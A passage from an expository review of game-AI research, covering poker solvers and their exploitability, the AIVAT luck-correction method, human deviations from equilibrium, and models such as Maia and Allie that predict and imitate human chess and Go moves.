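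The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand. An mbb is a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. To decide whether this was close enough to zero, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and who always makes the best possible reply to the program. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck alone could hide an average win of

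1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds

or about 1.05 mbb per hand. They call a game essentially solved when a strategy's exploitability is too small for a lifetime of perfect play to reveal with 95% confidence. The calculation also showed that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb per hand.

Researchers could then use Cepheus to compare match results with exploitability. In an extended version of the work, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) played it against earlier programs from their university, with a million deals for each program below. They played each deal twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck.

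| Program | Exploitability (mbb per hand) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than Polaris 2008 did, but its exploitability was nearly twice as high. Polaris narrowly won a match against professionals in 2008, although an opponent who knew its strategy perfectly could have beaten it by 235 milli-big-blinds (mbb) per hand. Good results against strong opponents don't show that a strategy is hard to exploit. In Go, too, human players have beaten a superhuman program by finding a blind spot.

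Over two years, members of the public played about 3.6 million hands against Cepheus on a website. It won by an average of 169.9 mbb per hand, but many visitors were probably weak players. The visitors with the best results would have included lucky players as well as good ones, so Bowling and colleagues split the hands of each of the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands into two sets. They used the first set to sort the players into five tiers and the second to measure each tier's results. Cepheus won 225 mbb per hand against the bottom tier and 87 against the top one. Even the top tier lost far more than the earlier programs in the table, although nothing suggests that these volunteers included the best professionals.

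### Libratus and the no-limit game

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, and the two-player version has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for the method behind Cepheus. In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by about 90 mbb per hand. Professionals consider this a huge margin, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes it as only on the edge of statistical significance. In the paper's simulations of the game, the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. Over 80,000 hands, that gives a standard error of about 46 mbb per hand, so Claudico's loss was about two standard errors from zero.

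In January 2017 Libratus, built by Brown and Sandholm, played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. The professionals shared a $200,000 prize pool, and most of each player's share depended on his results relative to the others'. Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand and beat all four individually. Brown and Sandholm report a P value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of roughly 40 mbb. That calculation treats the hands as independent, which is only approximately true because both sides adjusted during the match.

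Libratus first solved a smaller version of the game that grouped similar hands and bet sizes. It used this solution, called the blueprint, in the early betting rounds. Later in the hand, it computed a more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached. It couldn't treat that situation as a separate game, because the right strategy there depends on what each player would have done in situations that did not arise.

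The simpler way to solve a late situation is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. In tests on smaller poker games, this reduced the program's exploitability from 91 mbb per hand to less than 6 in one game but raised it from 41 to 397 in another, because an opponent can stop following the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm's method instead tries to leave the opponent no better off than under the blueprint, whatever cards the opponent holds. It reduced exploitability in every game they tried, to about 23 in the first of these two games and 10 in the second.

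Each night Libratus also computed responses to bet sizes that the professionals had been using and that its blueprint did not cover. It used their bets to find gaps in its own strategy and mostly did not try to exploit their mistakes. The professionals also had unusually good information about Libratus. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Brown's recollection that the players received a daily log of every hand the program had held, including those that would normally have stayed hidden.

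### Correcting results for luck

Burch and colleagues introduced AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck from each result, so researchers can reach a conclusion from far fewer hands. It requires knowing the strategy of at least one player, which is easy when that player is a program.

AIVAT begins by averaging over the cards the program might have held. The opponent could not see those cards, so would have acted the same way whatever they were. Suppose the program makes the 100-chip bet from the earlier example and the opponent calls. The program loses 100 chips if it was bluffing and wins 200 if it had a strong hand. Under its strategy, two-thirds of such bets come from strong hands. AIVAT therefore records a win of (2/3 × 200) − (1/3 × 100) = 100 chips, whichever hand the program held.

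The next step is to correct for the shared cards. AIVAT uses a value function, which estimates how much the program can expect to win from any point in the hand. For each card dealt, it adds

(average estimate over all the cards that could have come) − (estimate after the card that came)

Suppose one card in four helps the program. The estimate is +300 chips after a helpful card and −20 after any other, so the average before the deal is +60. AIVAT subtracts 240 chips from the result if a helpful card comes and adds 80 if any other card comes.

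AIVAT then makes the same kind of correction for the program's own random choices. If the program bluffs one time in three and the bluff happens to work out well, the correction removes the estimated benefit of bluffing that time. Earlier methods could not correct for most of these choices. The final figure for the hand is the averaged result plus all the corrections.

The corrections do not favour either side, even when the value function is poor. In the example, the program loses 240 chips a quarter of the time and gains 80 three-quarters of the time, which averages to zero. If the estimates had been +100 and 0 instead, the corrections would have been −75 and +25, which also average to zero. In general, if outcome a has probability p(a) and estimated value u(a), the average correction is

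Σ p(a)u(a) − Σ p(a)u(a) = 0

Bad estimates therefore make AIVAT less precise but do not bias it. A player cannot look better by changing style to suit the method.

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. The standard deviation per hand fell from 26.0 chips to 8.1. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs only about a tenth as many. The test used a crude value function, and a better one should reduce the standard deviation further.

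The guarantee holds only if researchers choose the value function before they see the hands. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, deliberately broke this rule using 10,000 published hands from a match between professionals and another program, Pluribus. When they tuned the value function on those hands to make the results vary as little as possible, every player appeared to have won more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are the others' losses. With different tuning, they could make it appear that Pluribus had won or that it had lost, both with overwhelming statistical significance. They stress that the original Pluribus result was correct and that they used its data only as a demonstration.

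### Pluribus and games with more than two players

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm present Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit hold'em, as stronger than top professionals. In its main experiment, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. All 13 had won more than $1 million at poker, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm developed the program with Facebook. The players kept the same aliases throughout, so they could learn one another's habits. They earned $0.40 to $1.60 per hand, depending on how well they did.

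Kim and Sandholm note that Pluribus lost chips overall. After correction with AIVAT, its estimated win rate was 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. Facebook described a win rate of about this size as one professionals consider decisive. The statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the estimate is 1.9 standard errors above zero and a two-sided 95% confidence interval just includes zero. The result supports the claim that Pluribus was winning, but gives only a rough estimate of the margin.

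Professionals also played alone against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each, and Carnegie Mellon reported that the program beat both. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player at this form of the game, later also played 5,000 hands. This design measures something different from the main experiment because the human's five opponents all use the same strategy.

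With two players, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game's value on average, whatever the opponent does. With three or more, it guarantees much less. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who chooses differently from the other two pays each of them a coin. In one equilibrium everyone chooses at random, and in another everyone chooses heads. If Ann follows the first while Bob and Carol follow the second, she is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one coin per round, even though all three are playing equilibrium strategies.

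Equilibria are also hard to compute in games with many players, and *Let's Read*, a forum summary of the Pluribus research, says that they may not matter in those games. Pluribus was not designed to play a proven equilibrium, and the evidence for its strength is that it won. Six-player poker therefore has no benchmark like Cepheus for scoring human decisions. A decision that differs from Pluribus's differs from how one strong player usually plays, but it may not be a mistake.

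### Where the programs agreed with professional custom

Players had long disagreed about limping, which means calling instead of raising as the first action of a hand. The conventional advice was to raise, because a raise may make the opponent fold at once. Cepheus's play matches this advice almost completely. As dealer, it limps 0.06% of the time, and no more than 0.5% of the time with any particular hand.

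When Cepheus is the dealer, it almost never makes the last permitted raise in the first betting round, even with a pair of aces, though some strong players often do. When it is not the dealer, it folds fewer of its starting hands than most people do and is much more likely to re-raise with a low pair such as threes or fours. Bowling and colleagues point out that other equilibrium strategies may play differently, so an action doesn't necessarily cost money just because Cepheus rarely takes it.

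Another disputed play is betting first in a new round after only calling an opponent's bet in the previous one. Many players considered this amateurish and called it "donk betting". According to Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It*, computers do well with it. Computers also play a wider variety of hands than experts used to.

The most striking difference between Libratus and human players was its very large bets. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown recalled that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held only $100 or $200. Professionals with the second-best possible hand would spend five minutes trying to decide whether it was bluffing.

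The earlier example helps explain why such bets can work. If the bettor bets 1,000 instead of 100 into the pot of 100, the opponent's equilibrium calling rate falls from one-half to one in eleven. A strong hand then wins an average of about 191 chips (the pot of 100 plus 1,000/11), compared with 150 for the smaller bet. The bettor can also bluff more, with ten bluffs for every eleven strong hands. This advantage depends on the opponent never having a hand that beats the strong ones. When the opponent sometimes does, very large bets become riskier, so players need to choose carefully when to make them.

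Brown says Libratus made these bets, called overbets, much more popular in high-stakes games. He is not a neutral judge, and professionals were also starting to study with solvers around that time. In *Don't Play Like a Solver (But Think Like a Solver)*, the professional player Galfond credits solvers with changing how players size their bets. He also mentions that Prahlad Friedman was known for overbetting before it became common. The programs probably made this unusual practice respectable.

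### How people depart from equilibrium

Ordinary hold'em is too complicated for researchers to know the exact equilibrium frequency of each action, so Van Essen and Wooders designed a simpler game for *Blind Stealing* (2013). The deck has one ace and three kings, and two players get one card each. The first player puts in one chip and the second puts in two. The first player then either folds or bets three more, and the second either folds or calls with two more. An ace wins the pot, and two kings split it. In equilibrium, a player with an ace always bets or calls. With a king, the first player bluffs half the time, and the second calls three-quarters of the time.

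The participants were 34 students who had played online poker for more than two years on average and 42 students with no poker experience. Each played up to 200 hands against a single opponent from their own group. Their final chip counts determined their chance of winning $50.

| Action with a king | Experienced players | Novices | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player bets (a bluff) | 65.6% | 69.0% | 50% |
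| Second player calls a bet | 74.3% | 78.5% | 75% |

Both groups bluffed too often, and the experienced players were closer to equilibrium in both roles. The novices improved with practice, bluffing with 72.5% of their kings in the first hundred hands and 65.3% in the second. By then, their averages were statistically indistinguishable from the experienced players'.

As a group, the experienced players called almost exactly as often as the theory predicts, but many individuals did not. In the second hundred hands, 15 of the 34 called at a rate significantly different from 75%. If all of them had been following the equilibrium, chance would have produced about two such cases. Some called too much and others too little, and these differences cancelled out in the average, so the average would have been a poor guide to playing against any one of them.

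Bluffing too often cost the experienced players almost nothing, because a bluff and a fold earn the same when opponents call with 75% of their kings, and their opponents called with 74.3%. But against someone who bluffs with 65.6% of their kings, calling with a king earns about 0.27 chips more than folding. An opponent who recognised this should have called every time, even though the equilibrium strategy is to fold a quarter of kings. Only one experienced player used a fixed rule with kings, which was always to call. This was the best response because that player's opponent bluffed too often.

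Van Essen and Wooders also had records of some experienced players' online games. Players who bet aggressively online also bet aggressively in the laboratory, which suggests that part of the departure from equilibrium came from habits players had developed in other games.

*Human Behavior vs Game Theory Optimal* (Hirose, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, found that players in real online games also generally bet more often than a solver recommended. Hirose used more than 8,000 hands of no-limit hold'em that he had played and recorded himself, and compared how often players bet on the flop and the turn with the solver's recommendation for the same shared cards. Players still tended to bet more in situations where the solver recommended betting more. On the turn, the excess was smaller when the pot was larger, which might be a sign of caution about higher stakes.

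The evidence is limited because all the hands come from one student's games. His result agrees with the laboratory study about the direction of the error, but Van Essen and Wooders counted bluffs with a known weak card, whereas his count of bets on the flop also includes strong hands. If the opponents in these games folded too easily, betting more often than the solver may also have been profitable.

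### Playing to exploit weaker opponents

Many professionals deliberately depart from what they call "game theory optimal" play. A solver's strategy protects a player against the toughest possible opponent, but it is not designed to exploit the mistakes real opponents make. In limit hold'em, for example, Cepheus won 8 mbb per hand from Hyperborean 2011, while a strategy designed specifically to beat that program could have won 106.

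In the final-round example, suppose a timid bettor bluffs with only one bet in ten instead of one in three. A call then loses an average of (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 200) = 70 chips. The equilibrium caller still calls half the time and so loses an average of 35 chips for each bet they face, while a player who always folds loses nothing. Scoring against the equilibrium would count calling as no error, even though it is a serious mistake against this opponent.

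Galfond argues that people should study solvers closely but not try to copy them. A solver might bet a quarter of the pot 90% of the time after one turn card, and three-quarters of the pot 20% of the time after another that looks almost identical to a person. Nobody can memorise all these differences. The solver's flop bet may also depend on precise play later in the hand, so a player who copies it and then misplays the turn might have done better with a simpler plan. Galfond would depart from solver play even against equally skilled opponents, because a player who never adjusts gives them time to look for weaknesses without worrying about their own.

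The main argument against exploiting an opponent is that it makes you exploitable too. A player who always folds against a timid bettor will lose a lot if the bettor notices and starts bluffing with every weak hand. Igor Kurganov, a former professional quoted in Scientific American, accepts this risk but takes it less often against players at least as good as he is. Brown and Sandholm did not have Libratus exploit its opponents, mainly for this reason, and it still beat four specialists by a wide margin. But Libratus could carry out a complicated strategy accurately, so its success does not show that a person should play the same way.

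To exploit an opponent, a player must also identify the opponent's error correctly. By the formula used earlier, a player would need to see the cards behind only about 25 bets to tell the timid bettor from one who bluffs a third of the time. Detecting smaller errors takes hundreds of observations, and players often fold without seeing the opponent's cards. Professionals who adjust after a few hands must therefore be relying on other information, such as what they know about similar players, and some of their adjustments will be wrong.

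Playing well against one's actual opponents is a legitimate standard, and arguably the more relevant one for professionals. Judging a decision by it requires estimating how the opponent was playing and what the player could have known at the time, and hand records contain only part of this information. When a professional folds a hand that a solver would sometimes call with, the record alone isn't enough to tell whether the fold was a mistake, part of a sound mixed strategy or a good read of the opponent.

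## Predicting the move a person will play

Chess websites have long offered engines of adjustable strength, usually weakened by limiting how far ahead they search. This gives amateurs a fair game, but many feel that a weakened engine doesn't play like a weak human. In 2020 McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested whether weakening a superhuman engine brings its moves closer to those of weaker players, and then built Maia to predict human moves directly.

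### Weakened engines and weaker players

"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior" sorted Lichess games from December 2019 into nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and took 10,000 games from each. Both players in a game had to be in the same band. The paper excluded the fastest games, each player's first five moves, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. This left about 500,000 positions per band.

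If weakening an engine made it more like a weaker human, each version should predict moves best for players in one rating band and less well for players above and below it. Weaker versions should also predict best in lower bands.

Keeping the openings would probably have made the engines look more human than they are. Levene and Bar-Ilan, in *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines*, used about a million games between people and 277,000 between engines, played up to 2005. They compared the moves chosen in the starting position and in 25 positions from the late opening. If people play a move with frequency p and engines play it with frequency q, their similarity score is

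1 − √(½ Σ p log₂(2p/(p + q)) + ½ Σ q log₂(2q/(p + q)))

The score is 1 when both groups choose every move equally often and 0 when they have no move in common. The average was just above 0.70. In the starting position, people and engines each advanced the king's pawn two squares in 44% of games. But engines usually take their opening moves from a stored book, which programmers often compile from human games, so the similarity is weak evidence of how engines choose moves when they have to calculate.

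McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested 15 versions of Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15. With the openings removed, Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version predicted stronger players better than weaker ones, and the deepest matched players rated 1900 about five percentage points more often than players rated 1100. The strongest versions were the best predictors at almost every human level, including weak amateurs.

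An engine searching to depth 5 plays better chess than one searching to depth 1, but it matched fewer human moves. Engines searching to depths 11, 13 and 15 differ considerably in strength but predicted human moves almost equally well. A shallow search presumably misses whatever lies just beyond its limit, even if a person would easily see it.

The test of Leela used eight versions of the engine, saved at different stages of its self-play training. Accuracy rose from about 26% for the weakest to 46% for the strongest, but each version predicted moves about equally well across all nine rating bands. One intermediate version, for example, matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

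McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not measure how each engine version would rate on Lichess, so they did not compare engines and people at exactly equal strength. However, the Leela versions ranged from nearly random to superhuman play, so Leela must have been about as strong as the players in each rating band at some point in its training. It showed no sign of playing more like those players at that point.

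Facebook AI (2019) found a similar result in Go with ELF OpenGo, a program that learned from 20 million games against itself. The program stopped getting better at predicting professionals' moves before it had completed 10% of its training, but it kept getting stronger.

### Maia

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine Maia models, one per rating band, each on 12 million games between people. (Leela can go from random moves to superhuman strength by playing that many games against itself.) Training raises the probability each model gives to the move the person played.

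Maia predicts the legal move with the highest probability, without searching ahead. Its input includes the current position and the previous 12 half-moves, six by each player. Adding the earlier moves raised accuracy by about three percentage points, perhaps because they give clues about what a player is planning.

The table shows where selected versions of each program were most accurate. Each band is named by its lowest rating.

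| Program and version | Band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weakest version | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, intermediate version | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia trained on 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia trained on 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
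| Maia trained on 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Every Maia model predicted human moves more accurately than every version of Stockfish and Leela in all nine rating bands. Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the model trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100, and this equaled the best result of either engine in any band. Maia's lead over Leela was about as large in positions with several good moves as in positions with one obvious move, so it did not come from easy recaptures.

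Each Maia model was most accurate for players rated near the band it had learned from, usually slightly above it. This may be because a model's top choice is the most popular move in its band, which leaves out many individual mistakes. A player who always chose the most popular move among people rated 1500 might well be stronger than 1500. Jacob and colleagues use this to explain why the weakest Maia models, when they play their most likely moves, seem to beat the people they imitate.

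Much simpler models can also distinguish skill levels. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* used seven models that were given only the last four half-moves and had no representation of the board. Each model generally fitted games from its own rating group best. Using a game's first 16 half-moves, the models identified the right group 31.7% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Their move predictions were poor, though, so a model can do better than chance at recognising a player's level without predicting moves well.

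McIlroy-Young and colleagues also measured how often pairs of programs chose the same move.

| | Maia 1100 | Maia 1900 | Strongest Leela | Stockfish, depth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | – | 65% | 57% | 42% |
| Maia 1900 | 65% | – | 63% | 46% |
| Weakest Leela | 32% | 28% | 28% | 23% |
| Strongest Leela | 57% | 63% | – | 47% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 43% | 46% | 47% | 45% |

The Maia models for players rated 1100 and 1900 predicted the same move in 65% of positions, although a 1900 player would beat an 1100 player almost every time. Most of what the models learned is therefore common to both levels. The two models matched each other more often than either matched the moves people played, because each model always gives its most likely move while people's choices vary.

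Maia predicted blunders better than Leela did, but every model predicted good moves more accurately than blunders. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict whether a person would blunder, using 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. On a test with equal numbers of each, it was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone. Adding the players' ratings, their remaining time and the engine's evaluation raised this to 71.7%. In the endgame study discussed earlier, ratings and time added nothing once the model had the position as input. The two results may be consistent, since the engine's evaluation could account for much of the blunder network's gain.

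### Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3

Because the nine Maia models were trained separately, models for neighbouring ratings could make inconsistent predictions. In the same position, the 1400 model might predict the right move, the 1500 model a terrible one and the 1600 model the right one again. Tang and colleagues replaced them with a single model, Maia-2, which takes both players' rating bands as input. The bands affect how much weight the network gives to different features of the position.

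Tang and colleagues measured how often the probability a model gave to the correct move rose with every step up in rating. This happened in 1% of positions for the original Maia models and 27% for Maia-2. They argue that smooth changes are more realistic because people improve steadily. People do improve steadily on average, but in some common endgame positions stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. A perfect model of human play would reproduce those exceptions, so it would score below 100% on this measure.

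Maia-2's predictions depended much more on the player's own rating than on the opponent's. Changing the player's rating changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6%.

Maia-2 predicted human moves slightly more accurately than the original Maia models. On test games from December 2019, its accuracy averaged 53.3% over three skill groups, nearly two points above the best single Maia model. But the original models were meant for different levels, and choosing the best of the three tested for each group gives an average of 52.4%, which reduces the gain to 0.8 points. Maia-2 improved more on perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the moves people played. Its perplexity was 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best earlier model.

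*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, which is designed like a language model but uses chess moves in place of words. It takes the full sequence of moves so far, both players' ratings and the time limits as input. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 91 million blitz games from 2022, in which each player usually had three to five minutes. Allie predicts the next move, how long a person would think and who will win, and it can resign.

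Monroe and colleagues published Maia-3 in May 2026. Its network, Chessformer, treats each of the 64 squares as a separate part of the input and calculates how strongly every square should affect every other. Part of this calculation adapts to how the pieces move in the current position. For a rook, it can give more weight to squares a rook's move away. Another part identifies the important pieces. Like Maia-2, the model uses both players' ratings. It also receives the seven previous positions, which raised accuracy substantially. Extending this to 31 positions made no significant difference.

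Zhang and colleagues made a test set of 884,049 blitz positions, and Monroe and colleagues used the same positions for Maia-3.

| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Adjustable values in the network (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Maia, nearest rating band | 51.6% | 92 million across nine models |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
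| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |

With this many positions, the margin of error is only about 0.1 points, so chance does not explain the differences. But the comparison is less fair to the older models. Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on slower games than those in the test, and it is given the current position but not the earlier moves. Some of Allie's lead probably comes from having those moves and from training on games played at the same speed as those in the test.

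The original Maia's score may also be too low. Both later teams describe it as working without earlier moves, although the 2020 version used the last 12 half-moves. If Zhang and colleagues ran it without those moves, its accuracy may have dropped by up to about three percentage points. Maia-3's lead over Allie is better evidence of progress in network design, because both models use earlier moves and were trained on blitz games. A version of Maia-3 with only 5 million parameters reached 55.4%, almost as high as Allie.

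GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, scored higher than Maia-2 when given the moves of each game as text. OpenAI did not design it to play chess, but its training text may have included many human games.

### A human model for Go

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing itself. In July 2024 its developers released an additional network that they had trained on human games. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, this network predicts the moves of players of different ranks and historical periods. Users can set the rank they want to imitate or choose a year of professional play as far back as 1800, according to the forum announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*.

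The human network can run beside KataGo's usual one, so a user can see both how good a move is and how likely a player of a given rank is to choose it. The developers suggest that teaching tools could use this to decide which of two equally bad mistakes is more worth reviewing. When the model was released, they noted that nobody had experimented much with it yet.

### Does looking ahead help?

McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that Maia predicted people's moves less accurately when it looked ahead, even though people look ahead when they play. Its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points when it searched ten times before choosing a move, and further search made no difference.

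Jacob and colleagues thought the problem was how strongly the search could overrule the human prediction. They used the search rule given earlier, in which a larger c gives more weight to the network's move probabilities. Both these probabilities and the value estimates came from networks trained on human games. Other researchers had shown that this kind of search approximately finds the choice probabilities π that maximise

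Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ τ(a) ln(τ(a) / π(a))

The term τ(a) is the probability the imitation model gives to move a, and Q(a) is the move's estimated value. The first sum is the average value of the chosen moves. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π equals τ and grows as they become more different. The number λ sets the penalty for departing from human play. For a fixed amount of search, raising c raises λ.

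Suppose the imitation model gives a knight move a probability of 0.6 and a bishop move 0.4, but the search values the knight move at 0.50 and the bishop move at 0.60. With λ = 1, the formula gives the bishop move a probability of 42%, so it still predicts the knight move. The bishop move's probability rises to 63% with λ = 0.1 and 94% with λ = 0.01. When the penalty λ is small, a modest difference in value can almost entirely override the human preference for the knight move.

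Jacob and colleagues tested several values of c with 50 search steps per move. For chess, they used three of the original Maia models. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on about 6,500 games from 2015 and 2016. The table gives move-matching accuracy in per cent.

| Players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
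|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Search improved accuracy in every row when c was large enough and reduced it in every row at c = 0.5. The disagreement with the Maia study therefore comes mostly from the choice of settings. McIlroy-Young and colleagues used the settings of a standard engine, and Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to that choice.

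Search improved the prediction of human moves only slightly, from 0.2 points for players rated 1100 to 1.1 for those rated 1900, but it made the models much stronger. In matches of 1,000 games, models using some search settings won more than 90% of games against the same network without search, while still predicting human moves better. After an adjustment to the output, search also improved the negative log-likelihood. In the same work, Jacob and colleagues also applied the idea to the board game Diplomacy.

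They suggest that search helps more with stronger players because those players plan more deeply. The best c was also lower for stronger players, which fits the idea that they notice smaller differences in value. Zhang and colleagues found that search improved Allie's predictions only for players rated about 2300 or higher.

But better predictions from search don't show that people search in the same way. Search could also be making up for things the network failed to learn. Maia-3 supports this possibility, since it doesn't use search but still predicts better than Allie, and its advantage grows with the players' ratings. Search might still improve Maia-3, but it isn't the only way to predict strong players better.

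### Matching strength as well as moves

A model can match most human moves and still be much weaker than the people it imitates. Suppose it adds an average of one serious blunder every 50 moves. This lowers its move-matching accuracy by at most two points, but the model has a 55% chance of making at least one such blunder in a 40-move game. Jacob and colleagues estimate that the Maia model for players rated 1900 plays hundreds of rating points below them.

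Zhang and colleagues tested this in live play on Lichess. The original Maia and several versions of Allie played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. One version of Allie always aimed for a rating of 2500, while the other programs were meant to match each opponent's level. Zhang and colleagues grouped the opponents by rating and estimated each program's strength against each group. A well-matched program should have the same rating as its opponents.

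One version of Allie ran 50 search steps before every move. Another varied the number of steps in proportion to the time it predicted a person would spend thinking, with an average of 50 per move.

| Program | Average gap from opponents' rating | Estimated rating against 1100-rated players | Estimated rating against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Maia, nearest band | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
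| Allie without search | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie with fixed search | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Adaptive search made the biggest difference against the strongest players. Against players rated 1100, both versions with search were somewhat too strong, and Allie without search was the closest match. These estimates are fairly rough, because an even split would give each program only about 190 games per rating group. The opponents knew they were facing a program, so the experiment can't show whether they would have mistaken it for a person.

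Overall, Allie matched 55.7% of human moves without adaptive search and 55.9% with it. But against players rated 2500, the search raised its estimated strength by nearly 400 points. Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar strength, and weakening Stockfish or Leela to a human level doesn't make its moves more human. Training on human games directly improves how well a model's moves match people's, but whether it plays at the right strength has to be tested separately.

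## What move-matching accuracy leaves out

Suppose that in a certain chess position, half of the players at some level choose a sound move, 30% choose a move that lowers their win probability by 2 percentage points, and 20% choose one that lowers it by 20 points. A model that estimates these proportions exactly will be most accurate if it always predicts the sound move, which will be right 50% of the time. No model can do better in this position without more information about the individual players.

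If the model always plays its best guess, it loses nothing, while the people whose moves it predicts lose an average of (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 20) = 4.6 points. To play as they do, it would have to sample, drawing its move at random according to the forecast probabilities. It would then also lose 4.6 points on average, but it would match a person's move only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time.

Researchers can therefore use the same model to predict one move, to forecast the whole distribution of moves, or to play by sampling from that distribution. Move-matching accuracy tests only the single prediction. The table compares the correct forecast with one that underestimates the probability of the serious error.

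| Forecast for sound move, small error and serious error | Move-matching accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Average loss when sampling (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% (correct) | 50% | 1.03 | 4.6 |
| 50%, 45%, 5% | 50% | 1.19 | 1.9 |

The two forecasts have the same accuracy, but a program that sampled from the incorrect one would play much better than the people it imitates.

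The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Siu and Istead built UniMaia, which uses a written description of the players and the opening to adjust a Leela network's move probabilities. They gave another version, UniMaia-Aux, further training with information about time and game endings. UniMaia had higher move-matching accuracy on all seven sets of positions they tested the two on, but UniMaia-Aux had higher expected accuracy on six.

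Siu and Istead suggest that the extra training brought the probabilities closer to the true frequencies. It may have, but overconfidence also raises expected accuracy, so negative log-likelihood would have been a better test.

This matters most for errors. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, describes a model of rapid games that predicts too few blunders, and attributes this to blunders being rare in the training data. But a well-fitted model would give a move that 5% of people play a probability of 5%, however bad the move is. Such moves disappear when the model plays only its top choice, but they should reappear at about the right rate when it samples from its probabilities. If they don't, the probabilities are wrong, possibly because the model lacks information that affects how people err.

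### The clock

Time pressure is an obvious candidate. Maia-2, Maia-3 and Allie don't use the players' remaining time, though Allie is given the game's time limits. Dziwniel and Lu trained two 23-million-parameter networks with Maia-3's basic design. One also received the time limits, both players' remaining time and the time spent on each of the last eight half-moves, while the other received zeros instead. They tested both networks on about 1.5 million positions from Lichess games played in May 2026.

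| Share of starting time left | Accuracy with clock | Accuracy without clock | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 54.76% | 54.18% | 0.58 |
| 20–50% | 59.41% | 58.60% | 0.81 |
| 5–20% | 59.60% | 58.45% | 1.15 |
| Less than 5% | 59.05% | 56.61% | 2.45 |
| All positions | 56.19% | 55.46% | 0.73 |

The gain in severe time trouble contributes less than 0.1 of the overall 0.73 points, because only about 3% of the positions fall into that group. Dziwniel and Lu repeated a shorter version of the training three times and found a similar pattern each time. The clock also helped more with stronger players, perhaps because they manage their time more systematically.

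Both models predicted moves better when players were in severe time trouble than when they had plenty of time, although people play much worse then. Many of these positions are probably late in the game, when there are fewer sensible moves. Otter was also most accurate in endgames. High accuracy in time trouble therefore doesn't show that a model makes the errors people make there.

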